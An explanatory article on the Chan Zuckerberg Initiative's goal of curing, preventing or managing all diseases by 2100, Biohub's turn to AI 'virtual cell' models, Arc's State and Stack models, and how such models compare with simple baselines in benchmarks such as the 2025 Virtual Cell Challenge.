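# The virtual cell and the Chan Zuckerberg goal of curing, preventing or managing all diseases by 2100

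## The 2100 goal and the turn to AI

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) is a philanthropic company founded in 2015 by Priscilla Chan, a paediatrician, and her husband Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. Its best-known aim is to help scientists cure, prevent or manage all diseases by 2100. Most of the couple's giving now goes to Biohub, the non-profit research organisation that runs their science programme. Biohub puts much of its effort into AI models of the cell. Researchers hope that a neural network, given enough measurements, could predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change before anyone runs the experiment. They call such a model a virtual cell.

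### What the couple pledged

Chan and Zuckerberg announced the goal in San Francisco on 21 September 2016. In *Supporting Scientific Research to Cure, Prevent, or Manage All Diseases*, Zuckerberg (2016) asked whether CZI could help scientists "to cure, prevent or manage all diseases within our children's lifetime", and said he was optimistic. CZI committed $3 billion over the next decade, or "more than $3 billion" according to BioCentury's *The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative other news*. Of that, $600 million was for the first Biohub, a research centre in San Francisco that brought together engineers and scientists from Stanford, UC San Francisco and UC Berkeley.

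In ordinary medical use, curing a disease means ending it so that the patient needs no more treatment, preventing it means stopping it from arising, and managing it means limiting the harm it does while the disease remains.

Prevention can be enough without a cure. No drug cures measles, but two doses of vaccine protect almost everyone who gets them. Measles still kills tens of thousands of people a year, mostly young children who were not vaccinated. Whether it already counts as "prevented" depends on whether the goal is to develop a working method, which is all a pledge to fund research can supply, or to get that method to everyone.

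Whether type 1 diabetes already meets the 2100 goal depends on the meaning of "manage". In this disease, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. Doctors have no routine cure and can at best delay the onset, but they have treated it with insulin since the 1920s. The founders described managing a disease in two ways in 2016. Chan spoke of managing it "as an ongoing condition", a standard type 1 diabetes met a century ago, at least for patients who can get insulin. Biohub's *Can We Cure All Diseases in Our Children’s Lifetime?*, an essay by Zuckerberg, has the stricter phrase "a non-harmful condition". Type 1 diabetes does not meet that standard, because patients still face dangerous drops in blood sugar and damage to the eyes and kidneys.

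Cancer that has already spread is the hardest of these cases. It is too late to prevent, doctors can cure only a few such cancers, and for most of the others treatment extends life by months or years. Earlier detection could make late-stage cancer rare, which would count as progress under "prevent", but people who still reached that stage would need a treatment that does not yet exist.

The goal is much weaker than "cure everything", and Chan was open about this at the launch. "That doesn't mean that no one will ever get sick," she said, according to The Mighty's *Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Announces $3 Billion Plan to 'Cure All Disease'* (2016). She expected that "our children and their children will get sick a lot less", and that doctors would be able to treat or manage whatever remained. Social Science Space's *Why Chan and Zuckerberg Cannot Cure All Diseases* (2016) contrasted these qualifications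 with the bolder question on the screen behind the speakers, "Can we cure all diseases in our children's lifetime?" Even the qualified goal still covers "all" diseases, which include thousands of rare disorders as well as the common fatal ones.

In November 2025, Zuckerberg and Chan recalled in *An update from our founders* a goal to "cure or prevent all diseases this century", which they now thought AI might bring closer. This wording omits "manage", so insulin, which controls diabetes without curing it, would no longer count as a success. The omission may be loose drafting more than a change of aim, since Biohub's *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology*, from the same month, includes all three verbs.

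### The argument from life expectancy

In 2016, Zuckerberg based his optimism on extrapolating past gains in life expectancy. He wrote that medicine had been a modern science for about a century, and that life expectancy had risen by a quarter of a year per year in that time. If the trend continued, the average would reach 100 around the end of the century. He told the Associated Press that the same trajectory implied solving "most of these types of things" by then, a weaker claim than the goal of curing, preventing or managing all diseases (Ortutay, 2016, *Zuckerberg, Chan pledge $3B to end disease*).

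If life expectancy rose by 0.25 years per calendar year, it would increase by 21 years between 2016 and 2100. That would take a rich country such as the United States from about 79 to about 100, but the world average would rise only from about 72 to about 93. At that pace, the world average would not reach 100 until about 2128.

The trend has not held so far. American life expectancy fell by more than two years in the Covid-19 pandemic and had recovered only to about 79 by 2024, when Zuckerberg's line would have put it near 81. The world average rose from about 72 to about 73 over the same years, also short of the line. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but the slowdown began before it. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) studied the United States, Hong Kong and eight of the longest-lived countries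 from 1990 to 2019 and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall. They judged that no more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men were likely to reach 100 unless medicine can slow ageing.

One reason is that much of the twentieth century's gain in life expectancy came from saving infants and children, who could then live for decades. Rich countries have few such deaths left to prevent, and curing a disease in someone of 85 adds much less. New medicine could still make life expectancy rise faster, as CZI hopes, but optimism then has to rest on that medicine rather than on the past trend.

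Life expectancy is also an incomplete measure of progress toward the goal, because a population could live to 100 on average while many people had painful illnesses. The goal also includes rare diseases, each of which affects so few people that curing it would hardly change a national average. In *If AI Can Model Cells, Science Can Deliver Cures*, Chan (2026) recalls working at a referral centre for rare childhood diseases, 95 per cent of which have no cure.

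### Early criticism and the replies

Many of the first critics thought the pledge was too small. CZI had promised $3 billion over ten years, or $300 million a year. *Is Mark Zuckerberg Going to Cure Disease?* (2016) compared the pledge with the $34.1 billion budget for 2017 of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. CZI's yearly spending would be less than one per cent of that budget. According to Popular Science's *Zuckerberg’s $3 Billion Isn’t Actually That Impressive*, the NIH was spending $10.42 billion a year on cancer and heart disease alone.

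The founders replied that they meant to fund something the NIH funded too little. Zuckerberg told Ortutay that society probably spends too little of its science money on developing tools, and that ordinary grants make it very hard to build a team like one at a large technology company. He was thinking of inventions like the microscope and DNA sequencing, which sped up everyone's research. Eric Lander, then director of the Broad Institute, a large genomics centre in Massachusetts, backed the plan and saw "no point in replicating what existing models do". I think this answers the complaint about scale fairly well, but only if the words "help scientists" are treated as an essential part of the goal, because if CZI supplies the tools, others will have to pay for most of the work on cures.

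Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, told KQED he worried that politicians might treat private gifts as a reason to spend less public money, at a time when inflation and budget cuts had reduced the NIH's capacity to fund research by 22 per cent since 2003. Cori Bargmann, the neuroscientist CZI had hired to lead its science, agreed that philanthropy could complement the NIH but never replace it. Good Authority reported the complaint that private donors can launch health programmes without oversight from the public those programmes affect. Free tools and open data partly address this complaint, but the donors still choose what to build.

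### From cell atlases to AI

Biohub's first project was a cell atlas, a catalogue of the body's cell types and the molecules at work inside them. From 2017 CZI also funded the Human Cell Atlas, an international effort to map the body's cells, and built CELLxGENE, a free tool for exploring and labelling measurements of single cells. In December 2021 CZI pledged another $3.4 billion over 10 to 15 years for projects including an AI institute at Harvard and an imaging centre (Offord, *CZI Pledges Billions More Dollars in Science Funding*).

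The atlases also proved useful for training neural networks, which need a very large number of examples in a consistent format. CZI had spent years collecting such data. In September 2023, it announced a computing cluster for predictive models of healthy and diseased cells (*Chan Zuckerberg Science To Build AI GPU Cluster To Model Cell Systems*, 2023). In *Why CZI is uniquely positioned to accelerate scientific progress through AI*, Chan explained that AI could already predict a good deal about single molecules such as proteins, and that the next step was to predict whole cells. A 2024 paper described what such a virtual cell should do, and in 2025 CZI launched the Billion Cells Project, a network of 17 research projects that produces data for these models.

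In November 2025, Zuckerberg and Chan made Biohub their main philanthropic effort and gave it "the vast majority" of their resources, leaving CZI as its support organisation. According to Ortutay (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Priscilla Chan shift philanthropy focus*, they had given $4 billion to basic science since 2016. This was more than they had originally promised. Biohub's budget was by then about $1 billion a year.

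CZI cut its support for other causes as it focused on this work. Earlier in 2025 it had ended grants for immigration advocacy and diversity programmes, though the couple said the move towards science had begun years before. Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025) reported that a free school Chan had opened in East Palo Alto was due to close in 2026. *The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative cut 70 jobs* (Lake, 2026) reported that CZI then cut about 70 jobs, roughly 8 per cent of its staff, because it wanted people with research skills.

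Biohub bought EvolutionaryScale, an AI laboratory of about 50 people that built protein language models, networks that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. EvolutionaryScale's co-founder Alex Rives, a computer scientist, became Biohub's head of science. Biohub (2025) also announced a tenfold increase in computing power, to 10,000 GPUs (the chips that train AI models) by 2028, and named four "grand challenges". The first is to build an AI model of the cell. The others are to improve imaging, develop instruments that track and adjust inflammation as it happens, and find ways to reprogramme the immune system against disease.

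### The Virtual Biology Initiative

According to Biohub (2026), a lack of data limited the models more than a lack of computing power. In April 2026 it launched the Virtual Biology Initiative to produce more data, committing $500 million over five years. Of this, $400 million was for Biohub's own data and measuring technology, and $100 million was for research elsewhere. The initiative's partners included the Broad Institute and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation that builds its own virtual cell models.

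The headline figure jumped to $1.8 billion in October 2026, according to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026). That total includes several kinds of contribution.

| Contributor | Amount | What it consists of | New in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million over five years | Measuring technology, data and outside research | No, Biohub pledged it in April |
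| US Department of Energy | More than $500 million over five years | Laboratory measurement, modelling and computing | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million together | Investment in technology and datasets | Yes |
| NIH | More than $500 million | Existing datasets and repositories | No, the government has already spent it |

The new commitments therefore total about $800 million, and about $1.3 billion remains to be spent. Some of that is not cash either, as pharmaphorum's *Biohub raises $1.8bn for its 'virtual biology' initiative* (2026) pointed out. The Department of Energy's share, for instance, draws on supercomputers and X-ray facilities at its national laboratories. The NIH's old data could still be very useful to the project once Biohub has put them into a form that a model can learn from.

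In return, the companies get one year of exclusive access to the data before it becomes public, according to *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push* (Constantin, 2026). One of them is Meta, which Zuckerberg runs. Rives defended the exclusive access as a necessary incentive and told Reuters that government-funded work would carry no such restriction, according to KSL's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*. A one-year delay is modest in medicine but long in AI, and it fits awkwardly with Biohub's presentation of the project as open science.

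Nobody knows whether the money will buy enough data. In April Rives told Axios that most current datasets cover about a billion cells and that Biohub hoped for at least ten times more (*Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology*, 2026). He added that "we don't yet know what the slope of the scaling law is", meaning how quickly the models will improve with more data. By October he had told Reuters that an accurate model would need billions of cells and eventually trillions.

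### Cells, genes and perturbations

Much of the effort goes into cells because people fall ill when their cells are harmed or behave abnormally, as in the three diseases that tested the pledge. The measles virus multiplies inside cells, type 1 diabetes begins when immune cells kill the pancreas's insulin-making cells, and a cancer is a population of cells that divide when they should not. Most drugs also work by changing what cells do. As a paediatrician, Chan wanted to see how a child's mutation affected different cell types, because a faulty gene can severely impair one kind of cell and leave another unharmed.

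Almost every cell in the human body carries the same genes, about 20,000 of which hold instructions for proteins. A liver cell differs from a neuron because it uses a different set of genes. To use a gene, a cell copies it into a molecule called RNA. It builds proteins from most of these copies. **Gene expression** is how active each gene is, and biologists measure it by counting the RNA copies. The count is an imperfect guide to the cell's condition because the amount of RNA does not determine the amount of protein.

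Older methods ground up a piece of tissue and gave one average for all its cells. **Single-cell RNA sequencing** gives a separate reading for each cell. In a common version, a machine traps single cells in tiny droplets, each with a bead coated in DNA tags unique to that bead. The cell breaks open and its RNA attaches to the tags. The laboratory then reads the RNA from thousands of cells together and uses the tags to trace each molecule to its cell. The result is a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene. Many entries are zero, partly because the method misses much of the RNA. The method also destroys the cell, so no one can measure the same cell before and after a treatment.

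An atlas of such tables describes cells as they are. It can show that a gene is unusually active in diseased cells, but that activity might be a cause of the disease or a result of it. To find out which, researchers need a **perturbation**, a deliberate change to a cell such as adding a drug or turning a gene down. One common kind, the **CRISPRi knockdown**, uses a disabled form of Cas9, the protein that cuts DNA in gene editing. A short guide RNA leads the disabled protein to the start of a chosen gene, where it blocks the cell from copying the gene into RNA. The DNA stays intact and the gene's activity falls, though usually not to zero.

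**Perturb-seq** combines the two techniques. Researchers make a mixture of guide RNAs, each targeting a different gene, and deliver it to a dish of cells at a dose low enough that most cells receive only one guide. After a few days, they sequence each cell's RNA and identify which guide it received. They then compare the cells that share a guide with control cells whose guide has no target, to learn which of the thousands of other genes became more or less active when the targeted gene was turned down.

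The number of possible experiments grows very fast as more genes are knocked down together. At 100 cells per knockdown, covering 20,000 genes one at a time takes two million cells, which is feasible. Covering all of the about 200 million pairs of genes would take 20 billion cells. These figures are for a single cell context, meaning one type of cell in one condition. A knockdown that does nothing in a resting immune cell may matter a great deal in one fighting an infection. Laboratories will only run a small fraction of these experiments, so a virtual cell is useful to the extent that it can predict the rest.

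## What a virtual cell is meant to be

The version of this idea that Biohub and Arc are pursuing comes largely from *How to build the virtual cell with artificial intelligence*, which Bunne, Roohani and colleagues published in the journal *Cell* in December 2024. The paper is a statement of aims that grew partly out of a workshop CZI hosted. Its authors, who worked at CZI, Arc, the drug company Genentech and many universities, have a stake in the project, and some now build the models the paper describes.

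An AI virtual cell is meant to be a large neural network, trained on data, that can represent and simulate molecules, cells and tissues in many states. It would need three capabilities.

One is a **universal representation**, a single numerical description of cells that works for any species, cell type or measurement method. Researchers could then compare a new sample with everything measured before. The description should also extend to states missing from the training data. For example, a model trained on inflamed macrophages, a common kind of immune cell, might predict an unknown inflamed state in microglia, related immune cells in the brain.

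The model must also predict how a cell changes over time and how it responds to a drug or mutation that no one has tested in that kind of cell. It should then suggest which molecules are responsible.

Finally, researchers should be able to run experiments on the model. They could screen far more perturbations than they could test in a laboratory, or estimate an expensive measurement from a cheap one, such as a cell's RNA from a plain microscope image. Each prediction would come with a confidence level. Where confidence was low, researchers would do the real experiment and add the result to the training data.

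Type 1 diabetes is one of the paper's examples. Researchers might use a virtual cell to look for changes that turn precursor cells into insulin-making cells and hide them from the immune system. They could then transplant those cells into the patient, which would come much closer to a cure than insulin does. Bunne and colleagues set no dates and call the work a "long-term initiative".

### Earlier cell models

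In 2012, a team at Stanford published the first model of a whole cell, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only about 500 genes. The team wrote the rules of its biology by hand, in 28 smaller models of processes such as copying DNA and making proteins, and ran these models together in steps of one simulated second. Researchers can trace a prediction of such a model back to a rule.

The drawback is that researchers must know the rules and measure how fast each process runs. A human cell has about 40 times as many genes as this bacterium, and small changes in one part can have disproportionately large effects elsewhere. A neural network needs examples instead of rules, but its predictions are much harder to trace.

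A virtual cell also has to predict how a cell would respond to a change, such as someone turning a gene down. An atlas cannot do this, and neither can a network that only recognises T cells or groups cells with similar RNA. A model that sorts cells well may still predict their responses poorly. Adduri, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State*, argue that developers have mostly optimised single-cell models for broad differences such as cell type, and that these models struggle with the subtler effects of genetic perturbations.

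### Embeddings and virtual instruments

Bunne and colleagues propose a design based on **embeddings**, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to things, such as cells, so that similar things get similar lists. Real embeddings are long, but if each cell had only two numbers, one could plot the cells on a sheet of paper and see the neurons in one cluster and the liver cells in another.

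The virtual cell would have embeddings at three scales:

- **Molecules.** Networks read DNA, RNA and proteins as strings of letters, much as a language model reads text.
- **Cells.** The model combines the embeddings of a cell's molecules with the amount and location of each, and with microscope images.
- **Tissues.** The model combines the embeddings of many cells with their positions, to capture how neighbours affect one another.

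Each scale builds on the one below. In principle, researchers could trace the effects of a mutation from an altered protein to a malfunctioning cell and then to a tumour.

People can't interpret an embedding directly, so the design adds **virtual instruments**, which are neural networks that work on embeddings. A **decoder** turns an embedding into something readable, such as a cell type, a list of RNA levels or a synthetic microscope image. A **manipulator** turns one embedding into another, for instance to represent the same cell after a drug is applied. If E turns a measurement x into an embedding, M is a manipulator, p is the perturbation (here, the drug) and D is a decoder, the predicted measurement is D(M(E(x), p)). The instruments share the same embeddings, so one laboratory could build an instrument and others could reuse it.

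Some research groups are building parts of this separately. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome 2, for example, works at the molecular level. It takes a stretch of a million DNA letters and a cell type or state, and predicts how active the genes there are and how a mutation would change that (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*).

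### State

The Arc Institute's first virtual cell model, State, works mainly at the scale of the cell. Arc released it in June 2025 and later published version 1.0 in *Cell*, according to *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*. Yusuf Roohani, a lead author on the 2024 proposal, also led the work on State.

State has two modules. The embedding module takes the RNA levels of one cell and produces an embedding meant to keep biological information and remove quirks of the laboratory that made the measurement. The transition module, a manipulator, takes a set of unperturbed cells and the name of a perturbation and predicts the resulting set of cells. It can also work directly on RNA levels instead of embeddings.

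State works on sets of cells because sequencing destroys each cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after a perturbation. They have to compare a population of perturbed cells with an untouched one. Cells within each population also differ, for example in whether they are dividing, and these differences can be larger than the effect of the perturbation. State therefore uses information from the whole set when it predicts each cell. During training, an algorithm compares the predicted population with the real perturbed one and adjusts the network to make the two more alike. On the largest dataset, sets of 256 cells worked best. Accuracy fell when Adduri and colleagues gave the model one cell at a time or averaged the cells first.

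This hypothetical example, which is not one of Arc's tests, shows how State would handle a knockdown of *HMGCR*, the gene for the enzyme that statins block, in a line of liver cancer cells. The training data include this knockdown in three other cell lines and some other knockdowns in the liver line.

1. Researchers measure the RNA of untreated liver cells. They adjust for how much RNA the machine caught from each cell and put the counts on a logarithmic scale.
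2. They feed in a set of 256 of these cells, either as RNA levels or as embeddings, with the label for the *HMGCR* knockdown.
3. The transition module puts out 256 predicted cells. If these are embeddings, a decoder turns them into RNA levels.
4. The researchers compare the predicted cells with the untreated ones, gene by gene, and a statistical test picks out the genes that changed.

A good prediction would show a rise in *LDLR*, the gene for a receptor that brings cholesterol into the cell, because liver cells make more of this receptor when they run short of cholesterol. The laboratory would check the prediction by doing the knockdown and sequencing the cells.

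### What Arc trained State on, and what it reported

Arc trained the embedding module on 167 million human cells and the transition module on more than 100 million perturbed cells. These totals overlap because both include Tahoe-100M.

| Dataset | What it contains | Use in State |
|---|---|---|
| scBaseCount | Public single-cell data that Arc's AI agents collect and reprocess in a uniform way | Embedding module |
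| CELLxGENE | CZI's collection of single-cell data | Embedding module |
| Tahoe-100M | 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines, under 1,138 drug conditions | Both modules |
| Parse-PBMC | 10 million blood immune cells from 12 donors, exposed to 90 signalling proteins | Transition module |
| Replogle-Nadig | 2,024 genetic perturbations in four cell lines | Transition module |

A model like this is only useful if it beats a **baseline**, a deliberately simple prediction. One baseline for the *HMGCR* example is the untreated liver cells' RNA levels plus the average change the knockdown caused in the other three lines. Another is the liver line's average RNA levels across all the perturbations in the training data, which gives the same prediction for every knockdown.

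At the launch, Arc Institute reported that its State model was 50 per cent better than existing models at telling perturbations apart on the Tahoe-100M dataset, and twice as accurate at identifying which genes changed. The first abstract of *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State* also gave a gain of "over 50%" on several large datasets. In the July 2025 version, Adduri and colleagues lowered this to "more than 30%".

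The gains were large for drugs but mixed for genetic perturbations. On the Replogle-Nadig dataset, State only tied with the average-change baseline at telling perturbations apart, and its predicted RNA changes correlated with the real ones just 5 per cent better than the best baseline's. A simple linear model did 20 per cent better than State at identifying the genes that changed most, but State was far more reliable at separating genes that changed from those that did not. Adduri and colleagues point out that genetic perturbations have subtler effects, and that this dataset covers only four cell lines, compared with fifty in Tahoe-100M.

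Even the good results leave much to improve. In one test on the cancer drug trametinib, State missed many of the 100 genes that changed most in each of five cell lines, though it recovered more than 30 and the baselines found fewer than seven.

The tests were also easier than the problem a virtual cell is supposed to solve. In the main tests, State had trained on 30 per cent of the perturbations in the test context, and on the other 70 per cent only in other contexts. Adduri and colleagues also tried **zero-shot prediction**, in which the model has no perturbation data from the test context. State could still rank perturbations fairly well by the size of their effect, but its accuracy on individual genes depended more on the size and quality of the dataset. They did not test State on a dataset without first training it on some of that dataset's cell contexts.

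### How much of the design State covers

State predicts RNA levels in cells grown or kept in a dish, which is a small part of what Bunne and colleagues want a virtual cell to do.

| The 2024 proposal | State |
|---|---|
| DNA, RNA, proteins and other molecules | Embeddings of genes as an input, predictions of RNA only |
| Cell images and the location of molecules | Not included |
| Tissues, with the positions of neighbouring cells | Sets of cells, without their positions |
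| Change over time | The state after a perturbation, without the steps in between |
| Combinations of perturbations | One perturbation at a time |
| Choosing the next experiment | Left to researchers |

RNA can still be informative about other things. Adduri and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate cell survival from RNA levels and gave it State's predictions. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.52 with measured survival, compared with 0.31 for the better baseline. This suggests that State's output carries some information about whether a drug kills a cell, which is important in cancer.

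In January 2026, Arc released a second model, Stack, which takes cells as prompts. For example, given immune cells treated with a drug and untreated cells from the lining of the lung, Stack predicts how the lung cells would respond to the same drug. It doesn't need retraining for the new cell type. According to Arc Institute's *Stack*, Arc trained the model on 149 million cells from scBaseCount and then on 55 million from CELLxGENE and Parse-PBMC. Arc used it to predict responses for about 20,000 combinations of cell type, tissue and perturbation, and checked some of the predictions in the laboratory. Arc says the predictions capture real effects but are less accurate than experiments. It recommends Stack for patient samples and other cases where perturbation experiments are impractical, and State where there are plenty of perturbation data.

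### Prediction without mechanism

Critics often object that a model trained on snapshots of cells learns correlations, not mechanisms. Arc collects perturbation data for this reason, and such data partly address the objection. If a laboratory reduces *HMGCR* expression and *LDLR* expression rises as a result, the model has evidence of cause and effect.

*Virtual cells*, a review of the field, points out that a model can match the state of cells after a perturbation without identifying the steps that led there. In a real liver cell, a shortage of cholesterol activates a protein that switches on the gene *LDLR*. The State model has no representation of cholesterol, so it could predict the rise in *LDLR* without this step. If researchers also gave the cells a drug that blocked the protein, *LDLR* should stay low, but a model that had only learned to associate the knockdown with the rise might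 still predict a rise.

Bunne and colleagues concede that they may have to give up on fully mechanistic models, but they argue that a virtual cell can still help by "narrowing the search space" for mechanisms, which experiments would then test. Roohani goes further in Arc Institute's *Yusuf Roohani, Arc’s Associate Director of Machine Learning, on designing the architecture*, saying, "We’re not aiming to build a complete simulator of the cell." He thinks even a slightly better choice of experiments could have a big impact.

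Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that 20 of 20,000 genes affect a disease and a laboratory can test 200. If it picks them at random, it will find 0.2 relevant genes on average, which usually means none. If a model makes each pick ten times as likely to be right, it will find two on average. The model would then be wrong about 198 of the 200 genes but still well worth having. However, biologists do not pick genes at random, so the model should be compared with the list an expert would have chosen without it.

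I find the reply convincing as long as an experiment follows, because the experiment catches the model's mistakes. It is weaker for the paper's more ambitious uses, such as a personal virtual cell that predicts how a patient will respond to treatment, because a wrong prediction could harm the patient before anyone noticed it. The reply also sets a much lower standard than the "high-fidelity simulations" the paper promises.

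Bunne and colleagues want to judge virtual cells by whether they work in unfamiliar cell types and genetic backgrounds, and whether they lead to biological discoveries. They admit that "unfamiliar" is hard to define, since a new cell type may mostly use combinations of genes already in the model's training data. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* similarly warns that evaluation can mislead, because predicting responses close to the training examples is useful but very different from predicting them in a truly new context.

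### The data problem

More data might make a virtual cell more accurate and better at predicting unfamiliar cells, but it is unclear how much is needed. Bunne and colleagues note that one public archive of biological sequences holds over 1,000 times as much data as OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They add that much of it may be redundant, and that some human ancestries and some species are overrepresented. They also want measurements over time, which are scarce. The relevant processes range from reactions that can take trillionths of a second to tumour growth over years.

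Rives thinks an accurate model may need data from billions to trillions of cells. *AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸* (朱, 2026), reporting on his Axios interview, puts existing datasets at hundreds of millions of cells, while his April estimate was about a billion. Bunne and colleagues wrote that single-cell data had been doubling every six months. At that rate, going from a billion cells to a trillion would take about five years. Through the Virtual Biology Initiative, Biohub hopes to have a strongly predictive model in about the same time. But perturbation experiments are expensive and laborious, so perturbation data may grow more slowly.

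The number of cells is also a poor measure of how much a model can learn. Tahoe-100M covers about 57,000 combinations of cell line and drug condition, with roughly 1,800 cells each on average. Another thousand cells from the same combination would mostly make a known average more precise, whereas cells from a new combination could provide information the model had no data on.

The next large dataset follows this logic. Arc Institute announced that it and Biohub are working with Tahoe Therapeutics, the company behind Tahoe-100M, to measure more than 120 million cells across 225,000 pairings of drugs and patients. The new dataset will have only a fifth more cells than Tahoe-100M but about four times as many combinations, with about 530 cells for each. The partners will use the data first and plan to make them public later.

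## How well the models predict real cells

The Arc Institute judges a virtual cell by whether it could replace a Perturb-seq experiment. Given untreated cells and a gene to turn down, the model should predict the change in gene expression well enough to guide research. Arc's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025) calls this a "Turing Test for Virtual Cells".

The test's difficulty depends on the model's training data. Suppose the data include knockdowns of thousands of genes in the liver cancer cell line, but not of *HMGCR*. Predicting the effect of knocking down *HMGCR* then tests the model on a new gene in a familiar cell context. The zero-shot version is harder because the training data include knockdowns in other cells but none in the liver line.

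Drug developers mostly need zero-shot predictions. Turbine, a company that simulates cells for drug research, argues in *Assessing a Virtual Cell’s utility* that testing models on genes no one has perturbed is artificial, because in practice the disease, genetic background or cell type is usually what is new. Many tests also use mainly essential genes, which cells need to survive. Knocking these down often causes strong, similar responses, which are easier to predict. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) adds that some of the most interesting cells, such as rare types and cells that do not multiply outside the body, are difficult or impossible to perturb directly.

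### Deep learning against simple baselines

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven deep learning models with deliberately simple predictions. Five were foundation models, which are large networks first trained on general data (here, mostly from unperturbed cells) and then adapted to particular tasks.

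The first test used K562 leukaemia cells, in which an earlier team had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The baseline added the two single-gene effects. If one gene raises *LDLR* by 1 unit and another by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this baseline.

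Adding the separate effects of two genes cannot predict the cases where they interact, which are a main reason to want a model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found about 5,000 such interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. The models were no better at finding them than a baseline that predicted no change from untreated cells.

The second test covered genes that were not perturbed in the training data, in K562 and in a line of retinal cells. None of the models tested here consistently beat a simple linear model, or a prediction that used the average expression across the training perturbations. The best method was a linear model trained on perturbations in the other cell line. Training on atlases of unperturbed cells gave only a small benefit, which supports Arc's and Biohub's decision to pay for perturbation data.

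The study covered only four datasets from two cell lines, and three of the foundation models were not built for this task. It also left out State, which Arc had released less than two months before. But other groups got similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025), Wong, Hill and Moccia of Pfizer beat the leading deep learning models with a simple baseline of their own. *Systema* (2025) reported that simple averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets.

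### Whether the metrics were at fault

Shift Bioscience, a company that uses virtual cells to study ageing, blamed the metrics. According to Drug Discovery News' *Shift Bioscience demonstrates improved metric calibration enhances virtual cell model performance*, the company analysed 14 Perturb-seq datasets and found that common metrics often failed to separate good predictions from uninformative ones, especially when the perturbations were weak. If a knockdown changes 20 genes out of 10,000, for example, the average error across all genes is mostly noise from the other 9,980. On metrics that did separate good predictions from uninformative ones, the models consistently beat the average, the untreated cells and a linear model.

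Bad metrics can also make a model look better than it is. Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that perturbed cells differ from untreated ones in ways that have little to do with the targeted gene, such as a general stress response. A model that has learned only what stressed cells look like can therefore seem to predict every knockdown fairly well.

Work from 2026 settles part of this dispute. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concluded that "the jury is still out". In July, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* showed on four datasets that a method without a neural network could match or beat deep models at predicting a new group of cells' response from a known response in other cells.

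Then on 1 December Google DeepMind released CellGemma, a language model trained on 564 million cells. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, compared it with eight other methods in 32 settings. They scored each method by the share of the achievable signal it recovered, since even repeating the same experiment does not give identical results. CellGemma recovered 49 per cent, while predicting the average response recovered 33 per cent. The best competing published model covering a similar range of perturbations recovered 31 per cent.

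The critics were right about most models, but a deep-learning model can beat the average response by a wide margin. CellGemma does this partly by learning how each response differs from the average. Its lead varies greatly. In cell lines that were new to the model, its predictions for the drugs in Tahoe-100M had a correlation of 0.73 with the measured changes, against 0.59 for the average. For new genes in the stem cells from Arc's 2025 contest, the correlations were only 0.16 for CellGemma and 0.11 for the average. DeepMind ran these comparisons on its own model, without an outside organiser withholding the answers as in a public contest.

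### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

Arc modelled its contest on CASP, the long-running competition in predicting protein structures that AlphaFold came to dominate. For the first round, Arc Institute (2025) knocked down 300 genes in a line of human embryonic stem cells and sequenced about 300,000 cells. Competitors received the results for 150 of the genes to train on, according to BiopharmaTrend's *Arc Institute launches Virtual Cell Challenge* (2025). Arc used another 50 for a live leaderboard and the last 100 for the final ranking.

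This tested the models on new genes in a context they had already seen, and it was easier than it might appear. According to the Arc commentary that Zhang reproduces in *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025*, other laboratories had already measured these knockdowns in at least one other kind of cell. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions, and over 300 made a final entry.

Arc used three metrics.

**Mean absolute error** is the average gap between predicted and measured expression. If a knockdown changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each, predicting no change gives an error of 0.02. A model that correctly predicts 10 of those changes, but also predicts a one-unit change in 30 genes that didn't change, is wrong about 40 genes, so its error is 0.04, twice as high. Almost every entry did worse than Arc's baseline, the average response to the training knockdowns, which was harder to beat than a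 prediction of no change because it included the changes that most knockdowns share.

The **differential expression score** is the share of truly changed genes that the model identifies. If 40 genes changed and the model names 10 of them, it scores 25 per cent, with a correction for models that list too many. In *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, LaPierre, who had entered the contest, found that nobody could have come near a perfect score. Using half of the real cells for each knockdown to "predict" the other half scored about 39 per cent, largely because random noise made some barely active genes look changed.

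The **perturbation discrimination score** measures whether a prediction is closer to the real result of the same knockdown than to the results of the others. It is 1 if the right knockdown is the closest match, and guessing gives about 0.5. Since the score depends only on how the distances rank, a team could raise it by exaggerating its predictions. Suppose knockdown A raises two genes by 2 units each, while knockdown B raises the first by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5. A prediction that A will raise both genes by 0.4 is closer to B's real result than to A's, but multiplying it by five would make it match A's exactly.

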